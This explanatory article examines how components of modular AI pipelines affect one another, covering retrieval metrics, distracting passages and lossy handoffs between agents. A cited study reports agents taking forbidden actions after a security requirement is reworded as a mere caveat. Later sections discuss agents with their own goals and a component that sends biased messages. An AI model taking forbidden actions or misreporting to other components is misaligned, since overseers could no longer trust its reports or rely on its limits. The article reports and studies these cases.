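# Externalities between components of modular AI pipelines

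## What is an externality between components of an AI pipeline?

Many AI systems answer a question in stages. One component finds documents, another works out what follows from them, and another writes the reply. In such a system, called a pipeline, the output of one component becomes the input of the next. Each component usually has its own score, and a choice that raises that score can help or harm the other components. Economists call this kind of effect an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to others that the person deciding does not take into account, such as the harm from factory smoke. In a pipeline, an externality is an effect of one component's choice on the rest of the system that the component's own objective does not include.

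### One question, three components

*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) gives the example of a pipeline that is asked whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The retriever, which finds and selects evidence, searches a collection such as Wikipedia and returns a passage about each mountain. The reasoner reads the passages and draws the intermediate conclusions that Mount Tamalpais is in California and that Mount Diablo is too. The answerer compares those two statements and writes "yes".

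One component can cause a problem that appears in another. Suppose the retriever returns two excellent passages about Mount Tamalpais and none about Mount Diablo. A person grading the passages for relevance might give them full marks, even though the reasoner has only half of what it needs. Or suppose the retriever works well and the reasoner outputs only that both mountains are near San Francisco. That is true, but the answerer must then infer the state or rely on what its model memorised in training.

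### Why builders separate the parts

Although a single large language model could handle the whole question in one call, builders split the work among components, partly so that they can replace one at a time. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey of systems in which a language model answers from retrieved documents, describes modular designs whose retrievers and generators builders can swap or reconfigure independently. In *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems*, Hoveyda, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2025) likewise want a design that can accept new modules without a complete overhaul.

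Cost is another reason to use several components instead of one model. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) compares single models with multi-part systems in object detection, question answering and mathematics. The multi-part systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the single models' accuracy, while cutting delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. Much of the saving comes from sending easy work to cheap models. A small model running on local hardware solved 78 of 100 school mathematics problems.

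The case for specialisation is more mixed. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the role descriptions from a team of language-model agents working on mathematics problems. Every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12% of opening rounds with roles, compared with at least 84.6% without them. The roles therefore did make the agents do different jobs, although the role-free instructions also asked every agent for its current best answer, which must account for some of the difference. The team's first answer was no better with roles than without.

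Separate parts are also easier to audit. An inspector can read the reasoner's intermediate conclusions, and Gravara and colleagues point out that builders can check and update a safety filter outside the model without changing the model. Replacement and auditing both depend on being able to judge one part without studying the whole, which may not be possible when there are externalities.

### System reward and local reward

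*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for tuning multi-part AI systems, gives a useful notation. A pipeline has K components. Component k turns an input x_k into an output y_k under a configuration v_k, which covers whatever someone can adjust, such as the wording of a prompt, the weights of a model, the choice of model, or the number of passages to return. The system reward R(v_1, …, v_K) is the score of the pipeline's final output, averaged over the questions it has to answer, and it depends on all the configurations together.

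The local reward L_k is the score by which someone trains, selects or judges component k alone. Suppose component k moves from configuration v_k to v_k′ while everything else stays fixed. The externality is the part of the resulting change in R that L_k does not register. If the two rewards share a unit, it is a subtraction:

externality = [R(v_k′, others) − R(v_k, others)] − [L_k(v_k′) − L_k(v_k)]

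L_k and R often have different units, such as a relevance score and a percentage of correct answers, so one can't be subtracted from the other. We can then compare the directions in which they change. A choice has an external cost if R falls while L_k holds steady or rises, and an external benefit if R rises while L_k holds steady. The notation comes from Wu and colleagues, and calling the gap between the two measures an externality applies the economic idea to it.

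They aim to close the gap. They call a local reward aligned when, for any two outputs that a component might produce from the same input, the output with the higher local reward also leads to an equal or higher expected system reward after the later components run. Updating one component can change the final score that results from the same output of an earlier component, so a local reward that was aligned before the update may not be aligned after it. An externality is therefore never a fixed property of one component. The same retriever behavior can be harmless with one answerer but lower the final score with another.

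### Incentive and information externalities

An incentive externality arises because a component's local reward differs from the system reward. Search engineers commonly score retrievers with measures such as nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives relevant documents more credit the closer they are to the top of the list. This suits a human reader, who skims from the top and skips useless results, but a language model processes every passage in its prompt, and a useless passage can mislead it.

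Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six language models questions together with one passage that contained the answer and four distractors that did not. A distractor was weak if the model, shown that passage alone, answered with a probability below 0.2 and otherwise declined to respond, and hard if that probability was above 0.8. Qwen 7B answered 87.78% of questions correctly with four weak distractors and 78.67% with four hard ones, and the other five models lost between 5 and 7 points. The whole loss is external, because standard retrieval measures give both conditions the same score, so L_k does not change while R falls by as much as nine points.

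Trappolini and colleagues constructed these contexts for the comparison, so their result shows that the measures can miss a problem, but not how often it occurs with a working retriever. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) examined what real retrievers return. Irrelevant passages near the top of the list distracted the model more than those lower down, and adding a reranker, a further model that re-sorts the list, made the irrelevant passages at the top even more distracting. Passages that the retriever wrongly scores as relevant tend to mislead the answering model too. A stronger retriever also finds the right passage more often, so the harm may only offset part of that gain.

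An information externality arises from what a component passes on, omits or distorts, even when the components' goals agree. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the same language model four times in a row on a mathematics problem, each time with a different fixed prompt. The stages were not trained or scored separately, so their aims did not conflict. The model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of problems when each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when each later stage could also read the original problem. This was the largest gap in their main tests, which covered 21 models.

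The same experiments also include an external benefit. One stage in a three-stage pipeline listed the numerical quantities in the problem. When Bu and colleagues told it to keep the stated relationships between the quantities as well, the loss from hiding the original problem fell from 36.5 points to 7.0 on the same model. Someone checking only that the list contained all the numbers would have seen no improvement.

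We can tell the two kinds apart by supposing that every component receives the whole system's reward. Any incentive externality then disappears by definition, but an information externality can remain because, as Wu and colleagues note, an upstream component may have no information about which inputs work well for the components after it. Real cases can mix the two.

### Who does the optimising

A local reward has effects only if something or someone acts on it. Often this happens through gradient training, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps towards a higher score. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that developers typically train the query writer, the document filter and the answer generator separately, each on its own examples, and that the resulting objectives can diverge from the aim of accurate answers. In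 other systems, the weights stay fixed and a prompt optimiser searches for better wordings. Some optimisers rank candidate prompts by score; others, according to the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), use an auxiliary language model to suggest improvements. The optimiser can also be a group of people, such as a search team that reports nDCG every quarter and so improves it regardless of the effect on the answers downstream.

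Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, add the possibility that an agent has its own goals. They cite evidence that language-model agents can acquire such goals and argue that a supervising agent that hands out subtasks then faces a principal-agent problem, which is what economists call delegating to someone who has different aims and knows more about the work. This is a stronger claim about what goes on inside a component than externalities require, because training, prompt search and team targets produce them even when no component has its own goals.

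Some components do not change during training. In one of the pipelines that Cao and colleagues studied, for example, the retriever only matches search terms. A frozen component has no incentives, but the person who selected it does. If an engineer picks a retriever from a public ranking, the configuration v_k is the choice of retriever and the local reward is its place in the ranking. This choice can also affect how other components learn. Cao and colleagues explain that their retriever sometimes returned a wrong passage, so the component being trained to read the passages was safer answering from memory.

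### Separate editing and separate meaning

Doubts about modular design are older than language models. The expert systems of the 1980s stored knowledge as rules of the form "IF A THEN B", and their builders valued being able to add or delete a rule without changing the others. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a 1986 paper whose online edition is dated 2013, argued that this ability covers two different properties. Syntactic modularity means that one can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, and the program still runs. Semantic modularity means that adding or deleting a rule leaves the others as valid as they were.

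In pure logic the two go together. If two lines are parallel they do not intersect, and no further rule can weaken that. Under uncertainty they come apart. The medical expert system MYCIN attached to each rule a certainty factor CF(H, E), a number between −1 and 1 for how far evidence E should change belief in hypothesis H. For such a rule to be semantically modular, the number must stay the same whatever else is known:

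CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅) for any other evidence e

Heckerman and Horvitz showed how easily this fails. In one example, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn that is equally likely to hold one white ball and two black or two white and one black. If the first ball is black, a second black ball proves that the urn is the mostly black one. If the first ball is white, a black second ball only brings the odds to even. The strength of the rule "a black second ball points to the mostly black urn" therefore depends on the first draw. Similarly, the sound of a burglar alarm is good evidence of a burglary until the radio reports an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. The burglary rule then supports a weaker conclusion, even though nobody has edited it.

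Their proofs cover hand-written rules, not language models, but the distinction also applies to them. If a builder replaces one component, the next one's prompt may stop working as intended even though nobody has edited it. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a later prompt had been fitted to an earlier model's tendency to return item names instead of catalogue numbers. An ideal version of the earlier component would have changed the phrasing that the later components relied on.

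Heckerman and Horvitz recommended influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which propositions bear on which others. After adding a proposition, an expert first reconsiders the arrows and then revises only the probabilities of propositions whose incoming arrows have changed. A pipeline's wiring diagram doesn't guarantee that revisions can be limited in this way, because its arrows show where text flows but not which features of the text matter.

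Karpas, Abend and colleagues were far more optimistic in *MRKL Systems* (2022). Their architecture has a router that sends each request to one of several "experts", such as a language model, a calculator, a currency converter or a database. They wrote that training each expert independently lets developers add new capabilities using few resources while "guaranteeing that they do not compromise the performance of existing ones". Only the router needs retraining. They were comparing this with tuning one large model on task after task, which can erase what it learned earlier.

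The promise holds in a narrow sense, since a calculator still adds correctly after the system gains a currency converter. But the system reward also depends on the router, which now has one more expert to which it could mistakenly send a query. The experts are coupled through routing, and Karpas and colleagues left the problem of routing well to a separate discussion.

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* later named this problem and defined it as a loss of overall effectiveness when individually reasonable tools or agents are present together. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard through which AI agents call outside tools. In one hypothetical scenario, a specialist for the code-hosting site GitHub joins a team that can already reach the site through a browser and a command line. The team must then choose among three routes at every step, and a change made in the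 browser does not carry over to the command line. The researchers also surveyed 1,470 tool servers and found name collisions among 775 tools, with 32 servers offering a tool called "search". Such collisions could cause interference, but the survey did not measure how many tasks fail because of them.

### Research traditions

No standard theory covers these effects. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, found that earlier surveys treated the abilities of single agents, their collaboration and their self-improvement separately, and that none systematically covered how to trace a failure to the agent responsible. Researchers also use different terms, including "tax" (Bu and colleagues), "interference" (Microsoft) and "role drift" (Cao and colleagues).

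Information retrieval researchers study whether search measures predict answer quality, while researchers on compound AI systems look for ways to tune many components towards one score. An older line of machine learning research covers models that feed other models. *Fixes That Fail* (2021), for instance, shows that a more accurate upstream model can make a retrained downstream model worse, because the improved input may require a more complex classifier than the downstream model can represent or learn from its data. Multi-agent reinforcement learning contributes the problem of credit assignment, working out how much each component added to the final result. Economics contributes principal-agent models, and AI alignment contributes the question of subsystem alignment, whether the parts of a single agent might work against the whole.

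## How does an upstream objective limit the later stages?

Each component in a pipeline can only choose among the outcomes that earlier components have left open. Once the retriever has returned its passages, the answerer may read them well or badly, but it cannot read a passage that stayed in the collection. Write R(e, a) for the system reward when the retriever passes on evidence e and the answerer handles it in manner a. The best result that any answerer can get from e is then

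V(e) = max over a of R(e, a)

If the retriever picks the evidence e that gives it the highest local reward, the system can score at most V(e), however good the answerer is. Different evidence might have allowed a higher score. Real answerers also fall short of V(e), by an amount that depends on the evidence, because a fact is easier to use in a short, clear context than in a long, confusing one. An upstream objective can therefore reduce the system's score by selecting evidence with a lower V(e), or by selecting evidence with a higher V(e) that the actual answerer handles badly.

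### How many passages to retrieve

The numbers in this example are invented. A retriever can return 1, 3, 5 or 10 passages, and each question has one passage that contains the answer. Returning more passages makes it more likely that the needed one is included, but the extra text makes that passage harder for the answerer to use. The answerer always fails without the needed passage, so the system's accuracy is the probability that the retriever returns it multiplied by the probability that the answerer then answers correctly.

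| Passages returned | Chance of including the needed passage | Answerer's success when it is there | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.595 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.624 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.572 |

A retriever rewarded for recall, the share of questions for which it finds the needed passage, returns ten. The system is most accurate with five. Moving from five to ten lowers accuracy by 0.052, which we can split into two effects:

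direct effect = (0.88 − 0.80) × 0.78 = +0.0624

external effect = 0.88 × (0.65 − 0.78) = −0.1144

The direct effect is the gain from finding the passage more often, with the answerer's success rate held at its old level. The external effect is the fall in that success rate, which recall does not measure. (Changing the success rate first gives +0.052 and −0.104, with the same total.) Going from three passages to five also has a negative external effect, 0.80 × −0.07 = −0.056, but the direct gain of 0.085 is larger, so rewarding recall still leads to the right choice in that range.

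A perfect answerer's accuracy here would equal recall. If the third column were 1.00 throughout, ten passages would be the best choice and the retriever's reward would match the system's. With a real answerer, ten is best only if its success rate at ten passages exceeds 0.624 / 0.88, or about 0.71. An engineer who installs an answerer that works better with long contexts should therefore reconsider the number of passages. The best number may also differ from question to question, but Hoveyda and colleagues point out that a static pipeline runs the same procedure for every query.

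### Relevance and usefulness

Search benchmarks usually reward relevance, but a relevant passage may contain nothing that helps answer the question. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation), Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) took passages that three benchmarks of scientific and medical text counted as relevant, and had GPT-4.1 grade whether each contained evidence for an answer. The share that did was 63.4% in SciFact, 43.4% in TREC-COVID and 18.6% in NFCorpus. The true shares are probably higher, because the grading was strict. In a separate check of 14 passages that GPT-4.1 and two other models had all rejected, one human annotator accepted 10 and another accepted 11.

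An alternative is to judge each passage by how well the answerer does with it. *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) proposes a method called eRAG that does this. It gives the answerer the question with one retrieved passage at a time, scores each answer against the correct one, and uses that score as the passage's label. A standard measure such as nDCG then combines the labels into one score for the retriever's list.

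Salemi and Zamani tested whether these scores rise and fall with the quality of the final answer, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On the Natural Questions benchmark, with a keyword-based retriever that returned 50 passages, nDCG based on human relevance labels correlated with answer quality at 0.179. Labelling a passage as useful whenever it contained the answer's wording gave a correlation of 0.357, and eRAG gave 0.505. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require two documents, the correlation was 0.021 for the human labels and 0.612 for eRAG.

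Part of that gap may come from coarse labels. The human annotations covered whole documents, and Salemi and Zamani counted every passage in a relevant document as relevant. Their answerer was also tiny by current standards, with 60 million parameters. And eRAG judges each passage alone, so it can miss passages that are useful only in combination. A passage about Mount Diablo does not settle whether it is in the same state as another mountain, but it may do so together with a passage about the other mountain. The correlation fell as the number of retrieved passages grew, which Salemi and Zamani attribute to eRAG scoring passages separately while the answerer reads them together.

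Ghosh and colleagues found that the answerer's instructions affect whether a measure that follows answer quality more closely helps an engineer choose a better retriever. They compared 11 retrieval systems from TREC RAG 2025, a public evaluation exercise, on 18 topics. For each group of topics, they picked the retriever that had scored best on the other topics, once by ordinary relevance and once by answer support. The same model then wrote answers from the chosen retriever's passages, and a grader measured the share of essential facts that each answer fully stated.

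Choosing by answer support changed the score by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.062 to +0.050) when the prompt asked for as full an answer as the passages allowed. It raised the score by 0.058 (0.020 to 0.107) when the prompt also encouraged the model to cover many distinct facts. A second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, found no reliable change under the first prompt (+0.002) and a smaller gain under the second (0.032). With only 18 topics, these results don't rule out a moderate gain under the first prompt. But the retrievers and the answering model were the same in both conditions, so a better retrieval score led to a larger gain under the second prompt than under the first.

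### Distracting passages

The invented example assumes that extra passages make the answerer less reliable. Amiraz and colleagues measured this effect in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters by adding one irrelevant passage to the one that contained the answer. A hard distractor, which tends to make a model answer even when it is the only passage shown, lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. A weak one lowered it much less.

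In one case, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, was in the relevant passage. The distractor described the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as popular but mistaken. The model Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

Even text that suggests no rival answer can interfere with a model's prediction. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied five older open models given a simple prompt after an unrelated sentence. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the raw score for "Berlin". Part of the harm came from a few attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. These heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence and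 drew weaker support from the question. Blocking about ten heads from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average and largely kept the benefit of useful context.

The harm a distractor does also depends on whether the retriever found the right passage. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions along with short statements. Some statements were true but concerned the wrong year, place or namesake, much like a search engine's near misses. When a model had answered a question correctly without context, adding only such a statement led it to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. Including the correct statement as well reduced this to 0.9%.

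False statements were more persistent. They misled the models in 75.4% of cases when presented alone and in 21.0% when presented with the correct statement. In the paired cases, the false statement misled the models 38.1% of the time when it came first and 3.9% when it came second. A retriever may therefore do more harm by ranking a false passage above a true one than by ranking it below, even though recall is the same. Wang and colleagues note that the first statement in their prompts was also the closest to the question, so their test cannot separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being closest to the question.

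Stronger answerers have reduced this harm but not removed it. In tests by Amiraz and colleagues, a hard distractor lowered the Llama models' scores by 11.1 points at 3 billion parameters, 6.7 at 8 billion and 5.9 at 70 billion. Even for the largest model, one such passage lowered the score by more than many retriever changes would raise it. The same passages also tended to distract different models, so replacing one answerer with another may not avoid the problem.

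*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested a far more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by adding distractors to existing benchmarks. On MultihopRAG, whose questions draw on several documents, random documents lowered its score only from 84.0 to 81.0, but hard negatives (irrelevant texts that resemble relevant ones) lowered it to 33.0. On MuSiQue, another benchmark of linked questions, the score fell from 87.3 to 37.4, while on a third, SealQA, it barely changed. These results show that distractors can still sharply lower a strong model's score, but because the distractors were deliberately difficult, they do not show how often an ordinary search would have this effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and Wang and colleagues tested only models of 8 to 32 billion parameters without step-by-step reasoning, so neither result shows how the newest models would perform.

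### Early commitment through question decomposition

A component that breaks up the question before retrieval limits the retriever's choices in turn. One question of the type found in benchmarks like MuSiQue or HotpotQA is "Who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*?" A good first sub-question is which character the series is about. The answer is Mickey Mouse, and the next search finds that Walt Disney originally voiced him.

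Suppose, in a hypothetical failure, that the reasoner's first question is who voiced the characters in the game. The retriever may find an accurate passage about the game's cast, and the answerer may copy a name from it correctly. Both score well on their local rewards, but the final answer is wrong because nothing they received pointed to the earlier recordings.

The arithmetic is similar to that of the passage example. If the first sub-question is right 80% of the time and, when it is, each of three later steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.95³, or about 0.69. Making all three later steps perfect raises this only to 0.80. These figures are also illustrative, and the calculation assumes that a wrong first sub-question never leads to a right answer.

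A mistaken sub-question tends to produce evidence that is true but about the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues studied how models respond to such evidence. When the statement concerned a different entity with the same name, the models switched to the wrong answer in 73.6% of cases, compared with 7.6% for one set of questions in which only the location was wrong. All the namesake questions came from a single source, so its wording may explain part of the difference. The models could still read the full question and notice the mismatch, whereas an answerer that sees only the sub-questions and their answers has less information for detecting it.

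Some pipelines never return to the first sub-question. The survey *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (Liang, Su et al., 2025) describes systems with fixed stages as "constrained by predesigned execution paths". It contrasts them with agentic systems, in which the model decides what to look up next as it works and can change its approach, but they answer more slowly.

### When a strong answerer can compensate

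One objection is that a capable answerer can make up for poor evidence, since it may already know the answer from training. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined how often models succeed without adequate evidence. It defined a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer, even if that answer is wrong. An automatic grader, which agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases, sorted questions from three benchmarks by whether their context was sufficient. The large models of 2024 answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient.

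Joren and colleagues attribute most of these successes to memory, but not all. Some questions needed only a yes or no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. In other cases, the passages contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from memory, or the grader made a mistake.

Memory also changes which upstream choice is best. Return to the passage example and let the answerer succeed with probability m when the needed passage is missing. If p is the chance of retrieving the passage and s the success rate with it, accuracy becomes

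p × s + (1 − p) × m

Once m exceeds 0.29, the best number of passages falls from five to three, because missing the passage now does less harm while the clutter does as much harm as before. A stronger memory can thus move the system's best choice further from the retriever's.

This calculation assumes that bad evidence doesn't affect what the answerer recalls from memory, but it often does. When Wang and colleagues showed models a true statement about the wrong year, place or entity, only 56.8% of the answers that had previously been right stayed right. Extra context also makes models less likely to decline to answer. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the additional answers were correct, but retrieval also led to confident errors when the evidence was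 inadequate.

Memory also can't help with facts that the model never learned. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) asked models questions about Aventuria, a fictional world. Without retrieval, two models scored 1.335 and 1.323 on questions that needed one passage, close to the lowest possible score. The larger model did no better than the smaller one. It named people and places that exist in Aventuria but were wrong for the question, while the smaller one made them up. A company's internal documents may pose the same problem, since a model has had little chance to learn them in training.

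Training an answerer to resist distractors can make it less accurate when the retriever supplies a relevant passage. Amiraz and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of highly distracting passages. On Natural Questions, its accuracy with no relevant passage in the prompt rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. With a relevant passage, its accuracy was 59.8%, above the untrained model's 56.7% but below the 63.2% of a model trained on ordinary reranked search results. Training on the distracting passages gave the highest overall accuracy, 49.4% against 47.0%, on a test mix that also included many such passages.

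The other way to compensate is to search again. *QAgent* (Jiang, Shen et al., 2025) trained a searcher that breaks up the question, issues several queries, examines the results and decides whether to continue, then gave its passages to a separate answerer. Across five benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter answerer gave 26.7% exactly correct answers with a single search, 29.0% when a reranker re-sorted the results, and 31.9% with the searcher. On Natural Questions, the reranker did slightly better than the searcher, and on MuSiQue the searcher raised accuracy only from 4.4% to 7.4%. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't measure how often the searcher recovered from a bad first sub-question.

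Each further round adds model calls and delay. Jiang and colleagues trained the searcher to choose one path as it goes because, they observe, exploring every way to rewrite and divide a question would take a great many calls and retries. Searching again also depends on noticing that something is wrong. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether a misleading true statement applied to the question, the models correctly rejected only 62.4% of such statements, even though each statement named the year, place or entity it was about. Even when a model had correctly rejected the statement in this separate check, it still chose the misleading answer to the question 20.3% of the time.

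## What information is lost when one component hands work to the next?

A component rarely passes on everything it has read or worked out. It sends a passage, a summary or an instruction, called a handoff, and the next component works from that text. A handoff can fail even when both components serve the same goal. The sender may leave out something the receiver needs. It may pass on a finding but omit its source or how uncertain it is. Or it may choose what to send by a rule the receiver hasn't been given, so the receiver gives the message too much or too little weight.

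### Three documents and one message

An invented example separates these failures. A claim is true with probability 0.5. The retriever finds three documents, and each one independently gives the right verdict on the claim with probability 0.7. An answerer that reads all three and sides with the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If the retriever passes on one of its three documents at random, the answerer is right 70% of the time. Discarding the other two lowers its accuracy by 8.4 points.

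Suppose instead that the retriever passes on only the majority's verdict. Accuracy stays at 78.4%, but the answerer can't tell whether the vote was unanimous. A unanimous verdict is right 92.7% of the time (0.343 out of 0.370), and a two-to-one verdict only 70%. The answerer must treat both as 78.4% reliable, which matters if it should answer only when it is nearly certain.

Selecting a document can produce less accurate answers than picking one at random. Suppose the retriever shows a supporting document whenever one exists, as a search for the claim's own wording might tend to do. At least one document supports a true claim with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, and a false claim with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. An answerer that accepts the document it receives is therefore right about 97.3% of true claims and 34.3% of false ones. The average is 65.8%, compared with 70% for a document picked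 at random.

An answerer that is not given the rule assigns a probability of 0.70 to the claim when it receives a supporting document. The correct probability is 0.973 / (0.973 + 0.657), or about 0.597. Giving it the rule corrects its confidence but does not restore the lost accuracy, because the probability is still above one half and the best answer is still "true".

Information is also lost when the retriever shows both sides without saying how many documents support each. Suppose it sends one document for the claim and one against it whenever the three documents disagree, which happens 63% of the time. In those cases the answerer can only guess, so its overall accuracy is 0.343 + 0.63 / 2, again 0.658. Adding the count ("two for, one against") takes only a few words and brings accuracy back to 0.784.

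### The data-processing inequality and Blackwell's comparison

A standard result in information theory explains why no later component can recover the lost accuracy. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that the upstream component has, and M the message it makes from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much learning C reduces the uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality then states that

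I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Rewriting evidence can't add information about the answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply this to messages between language-model agents. In their proof, someone who holds the evidence C produces the same message M from it and then follows whatever rule the receiver would have used. That person does exactly as well as the receiver, so the best decision from C is at least as good as the best decision from M.

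A later component therefore cannot recover what a handoff drops unless it can return to the source. But the inequality does not imply that every handoff loses something. In the example above, the count of supporting documents is much shorter than the documents but keeps everything in them that bears on the claim.

The statistician David Blackwell's comparison of experiments, from the early 1950s, ranks sources of information by how useful they are for making decisions. Source A is at least as informative as source B if one can produce B from A by discarding parts of it or adding noise, without further information about the truth. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every decision maker, whatever its goals and prior beliefs, can do at least as well with A as with B. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, because each is better for some decisions.

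Whether a random document or a selected one is more useful depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The random document is better when both kinds are equally bad. Suppose instead that rejecting a true claim carries a loss of 9 and accepting a false one a loss of 1, so the answerer should reject a claim only if its probability of being true is below 0.1. A random opposing document lowers that probability only to 0.3, so the answerer never rejects anything and its expected loss is 0.5. The selective retriever shows an opposing document only when all three oppose the claim, which lowers the probability to 0.073. If the answerer knows this selection rule, it can reject the claim in those cases and reduce its expected loss to 0.45, as low as if it had read all three documents. A summary that suits one receiver may therefore serve another badly, and a builder who reuses it for a new purpose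 should test it again.

Both theorems concern receivers that use what they get as well as possible. Tran and Kiela also tested real models on questions that require several linked facts, giving single agents and teams the same total allowance of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces. At 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and teams working in sequence averaged 37.6%. Single agents were the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every allowance except the smallest. That allowance, 100 tokens, was too small for useful reasoning in either design.

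*PACE* (2026) points out that the argument for a single agent assumes a fixed total of reasoning tokens and an agent that reasons as well over a long context as over a short one. If the agent reads a long context less well, the inequality no longer shows whether it takes in more information than a well-chosen message would carry. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which compares the harm from crowded contexts with the harm from lossy handoffs, cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. Discarding text can help a real receiver when the text would only have distracted it.

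### Summaries of summaries

Most multi-stage pipelines compress information more than once. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the effect in 56 small text games with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the comparison, eight agents played one round each, each passing only a 300-character note to the next. After eight rounds, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four. Across six models, between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost when agents passed on only notes.

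Liu let each writer read the record of all earlier rounds but still gave the next player only a 300-character note. For the stronger models, in the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. For one model, the share of a game's rules that the notes contained rose from 24% to 47%. The length limit was not the main cause of the loss, since the games' designer had stated each game's rules in 300 characters or fewer. Changing agents was not the cause either, since the chain did as well as the single agent when each new agent received the complete record.

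In these games, some rules become clear only after several rounds. A writer that has seen only one round and one earlier note leaves out observations whose meaning is not yet clear, so later writers cannot combine them. Research pipelines that update a running summary may have the same weakness, although the games were artificial and had a fixed list of rules to find.

Handoffs also lose details that the sender understood. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, a coordinating agent delegates coding to another agent that sees only what the coordinator writes in each request. The coordinator's instructions contain the advice to "include relevant context". On a compliance task, the average score was 0.18 for systems whose coordinator had a required detail but never passed it on, and 0.44 for the rest. This was not a controlled comparison, so the systems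 that lost details may also have been worse in other ways.

### Requirements that turn into caveats

A handoff can pass on a fact without conveying how much it should constrain the receiver. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent reviewing a request to send a vendor summary correctly identifies the missing security approval as a reason to stop. The handoff then describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent sends the summary.

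In all 1,296 cases tested, the reviewer had found the problem. When the handoff carried the restriction in full, the next agent never took a forbidden action. When the handoff left the unresolved approval to the next agent, it weakened or lost the restriction in 76.7% of cases, and the agent took a forbidden action in 60.8%. Compressing the message over several steps weakened or lost the restriction more often (97.2%) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9%), so losing more information did not always lead to more harmful behavior.

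Sun and colleagues designed the conditions to produce particular kinds of rewording, and the receiving agent was instructed not to treat caveats as a reason to stop, so these rates don't show how often ordinary pipelines fail. A light summary weakened the restriction in 25% of cases but led to no forbidden actions.

### Senders with different goals

So far the sender has had nothing to gain from a misleading message. A component with its own local reward may have. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, shows what happens to communication then. Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2017), in *Dynamic Signaling Games with Quadratic Criteria under Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria*, study a version with squared costs. The sender knows a number m, and the receiver chooses an estimate u after reading the message. Up to the sign of b, the costs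 are

receiver's cost = (u − m)²

sender's cost = (u − m − b)²

The receiver wants an accurate estimate, and the sender wants one that is too high by an amount b, which both know. Suppose a retriever reports the strength of some evidence, m, to an answerer, where m is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The retriever wants the answerer to overestimate m by 0.1. Exact reports are unstable because if the answerer took them at face value, the retriever would add 0.1, and the answerer would then do better by subtracting it.

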